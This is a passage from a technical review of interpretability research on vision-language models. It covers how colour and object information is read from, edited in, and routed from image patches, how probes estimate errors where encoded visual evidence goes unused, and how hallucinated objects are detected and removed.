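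The visual test, which did not include LLaVA, used 50 CLEVR scenes with one object each. Each model was tested only on the scenes it had described correctly. The researchers edited the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours towards a random new colour and shape. They then supplied the new colour as the first word of the answer and measured the shape's probability. iLens changed the answers more than the other methods on nearly every measure, with clear gains in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B.

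The largest reported effect was in OmniGen2, a model that also generates images. There iLens scored about 50% when the new words had to rank first, compared with less than 10% for the best alternative. The score for each edit is

$$\tfrac12(\delta_{\text{new}}-\delta_{\text{old}}),$$

where the two terms are the changes in success for the new and the old description. An edit that only destroyed the old description would give ½(0 − (−1)) = 50%, the same as replacing it correctly in half of the scenes. The separate results show that iLens suppressed the old words consistently, while its success at producing the new ones varied more between models.

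These edits show that answers depend on the states of the object's patches and their neighbours. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the feature from which iLens reads colour, because the method searches for whatever change most efficiently alters the answer. Edits along logit-lens and J-lens directions had much less effect, so a direction that works for reading a colour may work poorly for changing it. Editing only the colour and checking that the shape stayed the same would make the evidence more specific.

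The LessWrong post mentioned above applied J-lens directions to LLaVA. Its author exchanged the amounts of "dog" and "cat" in the hidden states. If $d$ and $c$ are the two directions, with length one and at right angles to each other, the exchange can be written as

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(c\cdot h-d\cdot h)(d-c).$$

At $\alpha=1$, the edit swaps the two amounts exactly. For a photograph of a Dalmatian on grass, the edited model described a "cat with black and white spots standing on grass". The animal changed but the spots and the grass remained, which would be unlikely if the edit had simply damaged the model. In a photograph of a dog next to a cup, the swap left the cup unchanged. Swapping two words unrelated to the image at the same strength had no effect.

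Other swaps worked less well. For a photograph of a car park, changing "car" to "plane" produced a "plane in the sky with a white car in front of it", which added a sky and kept the car.

If the model's preference depended only on the amounts of "dog" and "cat", the two answers should tie at $\alpha=0.5$, where the amounts are equal. They tied at $\alpha=1$, where the amounts are exactly exchanged, and "cat" won clearly only at about 1.25 to 1.5. Something else must therefore still have favoured "dog" at $\alpha=1$, about as strongly as the edited directions favoured "cat". The model seems to use these directions along with other evidence about the animal.

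*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* is a small study of one model, with 13 categories and 39 main photographs. The edits covered the prompt text as well as the image tokens, so the changes cannot be attributed to the patches alone. Repeating the swaps on the animal's patches alone, and then on an equal number of background patches, would separate the effect of the patches from that of the text.

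### How a colour answer reaches the output

When LLaVA answers a question about a car, colour information has to travel from the patches to the position where the answer begins. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, examined this step with COCO photographs of animals and questions such as "What is the color of the dog?". In one attention head, the contribution of position $p$ to the answer position is

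$$\alpha_p\,O\,V\,h_p.$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the attention weight, and the matrices $V$ and $O$ determine what content the patch sends. In their account, the weight depends on the animal and the content is the colour. A patch on a brown dog therefore needs to hold both "dog", so that it receives attention when the question is about a dog, and "brown", so that it can supply the answer.

They measured how much each position raised the log-probability of the correct colour. In 200 examples they inspected, the most important positions were on the animal. They then decoded what the 20 most important positions sent to the answer position. The correct colour had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.719 (a typical rank of about 1.4), compared with 0.017 for a random colour. The states of these patches also contained the animal's name, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.318, compared with 0.0004 for another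 animal.

Yu and Ananiadou selected these positions because they raised the probability of the correct colour, so the colour figure is partly circular. The attention result avoids this problem. When the question named the wrong animal, total attention to the 20 positions fell from 0.807 to 0.564. Attention therefore depends partly on a match between question and patch, but most of it remained after the change.

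The mechanism seems to come largely from the language model's training on text. Yu and Ananiadou gave the original Vicuna sentences such as "Dog is brown" and asked the same questions. Eight of Vicuna's ten most important heads were also in LLaVA's top ten when LLaVA answered the text version, and eight of those were again in the top ten for images. One head in layer 19 became much more important with images, as its share of the total rose from 6.2% to 19.4%.

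These are mainly measurements of ordinary runs. Neo and colleagues tested the route directly by blocking attention in LLaVA-1.5 on their 100 short-answer questions. In the table, 1.00 means no loss of performance and 0 means every answer became wrong.

| Blocked connection | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object to answer position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
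| Object and adjacent patches to answer position | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and two rings to answer position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All other patches to answer position | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent patches to last row of patches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All earlier rows to last row of patches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

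"All other patches" means every patch except the object and its adjacent patches. Blocking the object had its largest effect in layers 15 to 24, so the answer position reads some information about the object directly in those layers. The last two rows of the table test an earlier suggestion that the model collects a summary of the image in the bottom row of patches. Cutting that row of patches off from the rest made no difference for these questions.

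Replacing the tokens for the object and its adjacent patches spoiled 87% of the short answers, but two thirds of the performance survived when the answer position was prevented from attending to those tokens at every layer. Much of the information must therefore reach the answer position indirectly, most likely through the question's tokens.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found strong evidence for this route in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (CVPR 2025). They studied six kinds of question, mainly with the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B. One kind asks for an attribute, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?". They blocked attention in windows of nine layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer.

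Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image around layers 0 to 4 lowered that probability by about 60% on average. Blocking them around layer 10 caused a second drop, of about 21%, for four of the six kinds of question. Most of the early drop came from blocking patches outside the relevant objects, and most of the later one came from blocking the objects' own patches. The question's tokens therefore seem to collect general information about the image first and details of the relevant object afterwards.

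In the middle layers, the combined information moves to the answer position. Blocking this step lowered the correct answer's probability by up to about 30% for attribute questions. Blocking the direct route from the image to the answer position had little effect for most question types. The logit lens results at the answer position fit this order. Around the middle of the network, the probability of the correct word in lower case rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%. In later layers, the capitalised form replaced it.

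The wording of the questions may explain why Zhang and colleagues found so little direct flow where Neo and colleagues found some. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six kinds of question name both possible answers, such as "wood" and "metal", so information from the image can collect at those words. "What is on the bed?" names no candidates. The one kind for which Zhang and colleagues saw a slight direct flow was also an open question, about an object's location. "What colour is the car?" is open too, so its answer may depend more on the direct route. Blocking each route separately, and then both, on open colour questions would test this.

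Changes to an object's patches inside the language model can also affect a colour answer. Song and colleagues froze the object's visual tokens from a chosen layer onwards, so that later layers could read but not update them. They compared the scores of the correct colour and another colour in the image at the final text token. Freezing narrowed the gap, so the model used some of what the later layers had added to the patches. The test measured confidence, so it does not show how many answers would change. Fan and colleagues' retrained versions of LLaVA did well with far fewer updates to the visual tokens, which suggests that a model can learn to manage without them.

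In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found that, for longer descriptions, the prompt's tokens carry a rough summary of the image. They asked the 80-layer InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" and stopped the generated words from attending to any patch. The descriptions still named some of the right objects, with an F1 score of 0.4 against the original descriptions. Even with unchanged access to the patches, the score would be only about 0.8, because the language model that judged the descriptions was inconsistent. Allowing the generated words to attend to the patches only in layers 20 to 40 raised the score to roughly that level.

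When they instead blocked the prompt's tokens from the image, the score fell to zero. But in the published examples the model apologised or said that it could not see images, so the block may have made the prompt look like one without an image. The result therefore does not prove that all information about objects passes through the prompt's tokens.

Kaduri and colleagues' object scores ignore colour, but they tested colour in a side experiment. They gave the model an image with a general request to describe it, kept only some of the resulting states, and then asked yes-or-no questions about colour. With only the states of the prompt's tokens, the model was right 46.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention raised this to 80.0%, close to the 86.7% reached with the full image. The summary in the prompt's tokens did not contain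 the colours needed to answer these questions, so the model had to get them from the image tokens.

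## Using probes to explain wrong answers

A model that calls a red traffic light green may have failed to encode the red, or it may have encoded it but based its answer on something else, such as the trees behind the light. We can't tell which happened from the wrong answer, even if the model's confidence in it is low. Fixing the first problem requires a better encoder or sharper images, while fixing the second requires changes in the language model.

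A probe on the light's patches can help show whether the model encoded the colour. The model probably did if the probe accepts "red", and probably didn't if the probe rejects it. Neither conclusion is certain, because a probe can rely on other cues or miss information that another readout would find. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), probes on averaged patch vectors missed exact object counts, but readouts that used the separate patches and were trained on more objects could recover them.

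### Errors with detected evidence

Veikherman and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate how common each kind of error is. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in VAW photographs. Each question listed eleven colours, fifteen materials or five shapes in random order, and the model had to choose one. LLaVA was wrong 39.2% of the time.

Each error was checked with VELens, the probe built on word ranks, to see whether the object and its correct attribute were both detectable in the object's region. An error counted as a failure to use encoded evidence if both were detectable, and as a failure to encode the evidence if either was missing. By this count, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were failures to use encoded evidence, and the pattern was similar for colour, material and shape.

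### Allowing for the probe's mistakes

The true share of such errors, $\mu$, may differ from these estimates because the probe is imperfect. Let $M=1$ mean that the probe detects both the object and the attribute, and $M=0$ that it does not. Let $q$ be the chance that it correctly reports nothing when the evidence really is missing. The errors with $M=0$ include a share $(1-\mu)\,q$ where the evidence is missing and the probe is right. They may also include errors where the probe overlooked evidence, so

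$$P(M=0)\ \ge\ (1-\mu)\,q,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \mu\ \ge\ 1-\frac{P(M=0)}{q}.$$

Nobody can measure $q$ directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues therefore added noise to the object and counted how often the probe then found nothing. They assume that $q$ is at least this high, since a probe should find nothing at least as often when evidence is absent as when noise has only weakened it. For an upper bound, they made the object stand out by blurring everything around it, and assumed that the probe detects evidence that is really there at least as often as it does in these blurred images. Their theorem combines the two:

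$$1-\frac{P(M=0)}{P(M_{\text{noise}}=0)}\ \le\ \mu\ \le\ \frac{P(M=1)}{P(M_{\text{blur}}=1)}$$

All four probabilities refer to the questions that the model got wrong with the original images.

For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 100 − 84.4 = 15.6% of errors. The published lower bound is 77.5%, which implies that it found nothing in about 69% of them after the researchers added noise:

$$1-\frac{0.156}{0.693}\approx 0.775$$

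For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%, which implies a figure of about 77%.

In the noise experiment, the paper gives LLaVA's detection rate among the original errors as 86.5% with no noise, rather than 84.4%, and does not explain the difference. The difference matters little, because starting from 86.5% would raise the lower bound to about 80%. Blurring the surroundings increased detection only to 88.8%, so the upper bound is at least 95% and rules out very little.

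The lower bound depends much more on how often the probe reports evidence that isn't there. The table applies the formula to LLaVA with different rates of this error.

| Probe reports evidence when it is missing | Lower bound on unused evidence |
|---|---|
| never | 84% |
| 31% of the time (the published assumption) | 77.5% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 70% | 48% |
| 84% | about 0% |

The noise test may underestimate this rate. At the strength the researchers chose, each pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 becomes $\sqrt{0.7}\,x+\sqrt{0.3}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and they clip results to the same range. A pure red patch would still average about RGB (180, 54, 54), which is clearly red. The noise mostly destroys edges and texture. The probe may find nothing in such an image because the object is hard to recognise or because the image is unlike the training photographs.

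In a clean photograph, the object is easy to recognise even if the model failed to encode its colour, so the probe might accept the object's typical colour. It could then report missing evidence as present more than 31% of the time, and the true share could fall below the published bound. However, the noisy images still contain some real evidence, which makes the bound more cautious. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

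### Why the probe's task is easier

The model and the probe use the same list of colours, but the model has to find the traffic light and choose among eleven answers. The probe receives the light's location from the annotators and the correct answer from the label, and only has to accept or reject that answer.

VELens also makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each colour, so it could accept both "red" and "green" at the same light, and the error would still count as unused evidence for red. A stricter analysis would count only the errors where the probe gives the correct colour a higher probability than the model's answer.

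Some of the errors may be disagreements about names. Beige counts as white in this study, so a model that calls a beige sofa "brown" is marked wrong. The probe was trained on the same labels and may predict "white", which would make a difference in naming look like a failure to use evidence. The shape list maps "octagonal" to "triangular", so a model that recognises a stop sign's shape perfectly would probably still choose another answer, such as "round". Checking a sample of errors by hand would show how common such cases are.

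An object's typical colour could bias the estimate in either direction. The probe might accept "red" at a stop sign because it detects the sign rather than the colour. If a model answers "yellow" for a green banana, a probe that relies on the banana's typical colour would reject "green", making the evidence for the correct answer seem missing.

Testing VELens on recoloured objects could settle this, but Veikherman and colleagues do not report such a test. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) describes a suitable set of images, in which each object's new colour was drawn from those that LLaVA-NeXT ranked least likely for it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 of these images.

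A study of counting, *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), comes close. It uses altered images in which the true count conflicts with the familiar one, so a probe that relied on the kind of object would give the wrong number. When Qwen models answered with the familiar count, a probe gave the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These shares are large, though lower than those for colour, material and shape. The test was somewhat lenient, because the probes were small neural networks and only one of several layers had to succeed.

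The probes read the last token of the prompt, so in these cases information about the true count had already passed from the patches to the position where the answer begins. In later layers, the probes increasingly predicted the familiar count. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports a similar order. Probes for the true count did well early in the network, while probes for the number the model would give peaked only in the last layers. Evidence described as "not used" may therefore have reached the answer position and been outweighed there by something else.

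Questions that require knowledge can also fail because a model may represent a bird's appearance accurately without having learned its species. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) attributes 6% to 26% of outcomes on photographs from the nature database iNaturalist to this lack of knowledge, depending on the model. Plain colour questions mostly avoid this problem.

### Raising attention to the object

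If a model has encoded the colour but isn't using it, directing more attention to the object should correct some answers. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by adding 2 to the attention scores, before the softmax, from every text token in the question to the object's patches. They did this in every layer and attention head. It multiplies the object's weight relative to everything else by $e^2\approx 7.4$. If a word gave 10% of its attention to the traffic light, it would now give

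$$\frac{0.1\times 7.4}{0.1\times 7.4+0.9}\approx 45\%.$$

The intervention corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the others, which suggests that the two groups differ in more than the probe's label. But about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so too little attention to the object cannot fully explain most of them. Where the intervention corrected errors without detected evidence, either the probe had missed the evidence or the intervention pushed the model to a different answer that happened to be right.

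The gap between the correction rates of 25.2% and 12% could have other causes. If an annotator labelled a red car "blue", the probe probably won't detect blue, and raising attention to the car should not make the model answer "blue" either. Wrong labels would therefore lower the correction rate among errors without detected evidence. Large, clear objects may also be easier for the probe to read and for the model to get right on a second attempt. Comparing errors on objects of similar size would reduce this problem. Raising attention to a random region would show how many answers change for unrelated reasons.

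The intervention also made 4.74% of correct answers wrong. If these rates all applied to LLaVA, then out of 1,000 questions the intervention would correct about 91 of the 392 errors and spoil about 29 of the 608 correct answers, a net gain of about 62 correct answers.

In practice, nobody will have marked the object's location in advance. *Seeing but Not Believing*, presented at ICLR 2026, uses the model's attention in deep layers to find the relevant region and highlight it. This improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models and required no training. The deep layers often attended to the right region even when the answer was wrong, which again suggests that attending to the evidence does not guarantee the right answer.

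### Comparing models with their own encoders

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap on tasks other than colour naming. They used models that join a fixed vision encoder to Vicuna, so they could test the same encoder with and without the language model. In one task, the first image has a marked point and the second has four lettered points, and the model must output the letter of the matching point. The direct readout of the encoder selects the lettered point whose patch vector is most similar to the marked point's. Only the depth task needed a trained readout.

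The table shows the percentage of correct answers with CLIP as the encoder. In the last column, the model received a blank image.

| Task | Guessing | CLIP readout | Whole model | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer? | 50 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Which image has the same art style? | 50 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Match a point after a change of light or viewpoint | 25 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
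| Match parts of similar objects | 25 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same function | 25 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Find the different object | 25–33 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

On most of these tasks, the model did hardly any better with the image than without it. Direct readouts generally worked about as well at the connector and in the language model's layers, so the information was still present there.

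Fu and colleagues then separately fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters in each. Tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. In the point-matching tasks, it also increased attention to the marked points. These results support their conclusion that the language model's use of visual information is the main bottleneck.

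These overall scores imply a minimum for how often the readout is right when the model is wrong. On the depth task, the whole model was wrong on 37.7% of questions and the readout on 14.8%. Even if all the readout's errors fell on questions the model also got wrong, the readout would still be right on 61% of the model's errors (22.9 of 37.7 percentage points). Guessing between the two options would be right on about half of them.

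As with VELens, the readout has an easier task than the model. It receives the positions of the points and a rule for comparing them, while the model has to find the points, read the letters and work out what to compare. The model may therefore fail in some cases because it has not learned how to do the task. Fine-tuning could help with this as well as with access to the visual information, so an improvement after fine-tuning does not show which problem caused the failures.

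### Reading what patches send to the text

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) compared readouts with the model's answers question by question. The readouts came from the patches' value vectors, which the model stores in its key-value cache for use in processing later text. These vectors are closer than the encoder's output to the information the model can use when it answers.

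The paper reports how often the model answered wrongly even though its value vectors supported the right answer, as percentages of all questions. Dividing these percentages by the model's error rate gives the share of errors where this happened.

| Task | Model wrong | Model wrong, values right | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | 46.2% | 33.3% | 72% |
| Visual similarity | 20.7% | 18.5% | 89% |
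| Matching parts of objects | 64% | 7.5% | 12% |

The first two tasks have two options, so random guessing would be right on about half of the errors. This makes the 72% for art style less impressive, but the 89% for visual similarity is still strong. When the model had to match parts of objects, the readout usually failed too. The share of errors with unused evidence depends on the task, so the 84.4% for LLaVA-1.6 should not be applied to other kinds of questions.

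Liu, Kamath and colleagues agree with Fu and colleagues that models leave much of their visual information unused, but they also found losses in the encoder. Their main model, LLaVA-OneVision, uses a SigLIP encoder that was trained further together with the language model. The original SigLIP did better on all six of their visual tests than the retrained version did when read after the connector. The language model's best value vectors made up for this on only three tests. Fu and colleagues could not have seen such a loss in their main experiments because they kept the encoders fixed.

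Some errors fit neither category. In the last ten layers, some attention heads had keys, the vectors that attention scores depend on, that were almost the same for every image. When the researchers stopped text from attending to image positions in those heads, the score on POPE, a test about whether an object is present, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Information from those positions had apparently been making the model's answers worse.

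### Objects that the model invents

When a model mentions a chair that is not in the photograph, the evidence for the right answer is that no patch shows a chair. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the logit lens could detect this absence. They scored each object in a model's caption with $c_o$, the highest probability the lens assigns to the object's name at any patch and layer.

Real objects generally scored higher than invented ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.68 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.83 for InstructBLIP. The probability the model assigned to each object's word when writing the caption did much worse, at 0.47 and 0.55. The image patches therefore contained information about which objects were real that these probabilities did not reflect. This agrees with the results on unused evidence, although an AUC of 0.68 is too low to judge single objects reliably.

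Jiang and colleagues also edited invented objects out of the patches. They took the hidden state $t$ of the object's name from a text-only run and subtracted its direction from every patch state $k$ for which $k\cdot t$ was positive:

$$k'=k-\alpha\,\frac{k\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t$$

When the researchers specified which objects in LLaVA's captions were invented, editing them one at a time removed 86.0% of them. The same edit removed only 6.9% of the real objects. In a more realistic test, the method first used low lens probability to detect invented objects. Editing then reduced the number of invented objects in 500 captions from 583 to 444 for LLaVA (23.8%) and from 564 to 419 for InstructBLIP (25.7%).

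The high removal rate suggests that the patches contained weak evidence for a chair and that the model relied on it. Veikherman and colleagues propose a different cause, the language model's expectations about living rooms. If the invented chair came only from those expectations, removing "chair" from the patches should have little effect.

However, the edit did more than remove that evidence. Setting $\alpha=1$ deletes the component along $t$ exactly, but the researchers used $\alpha=3.5$ for LLaVA, which leaves −2.5 times the original component and so pushes the patches away from "chair". This might also suppress a chair that came from the language model's expectations. The removal rate at $\alpha=1$ would be better evidence about the cause.

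For colours, Jiang and colleagues show only selected examples of corrected answers, all from InstructBLIP. The same method could help explain the wrong answer about the traffic light. If removing "green" from the light's patches at $\alpha=1$ changed the answer to "red", but the same edit elsewhere did not, the error would have come at least partly from false evidence for green at the light. VELens could miss this cause because it checks only whether the patches support "red".
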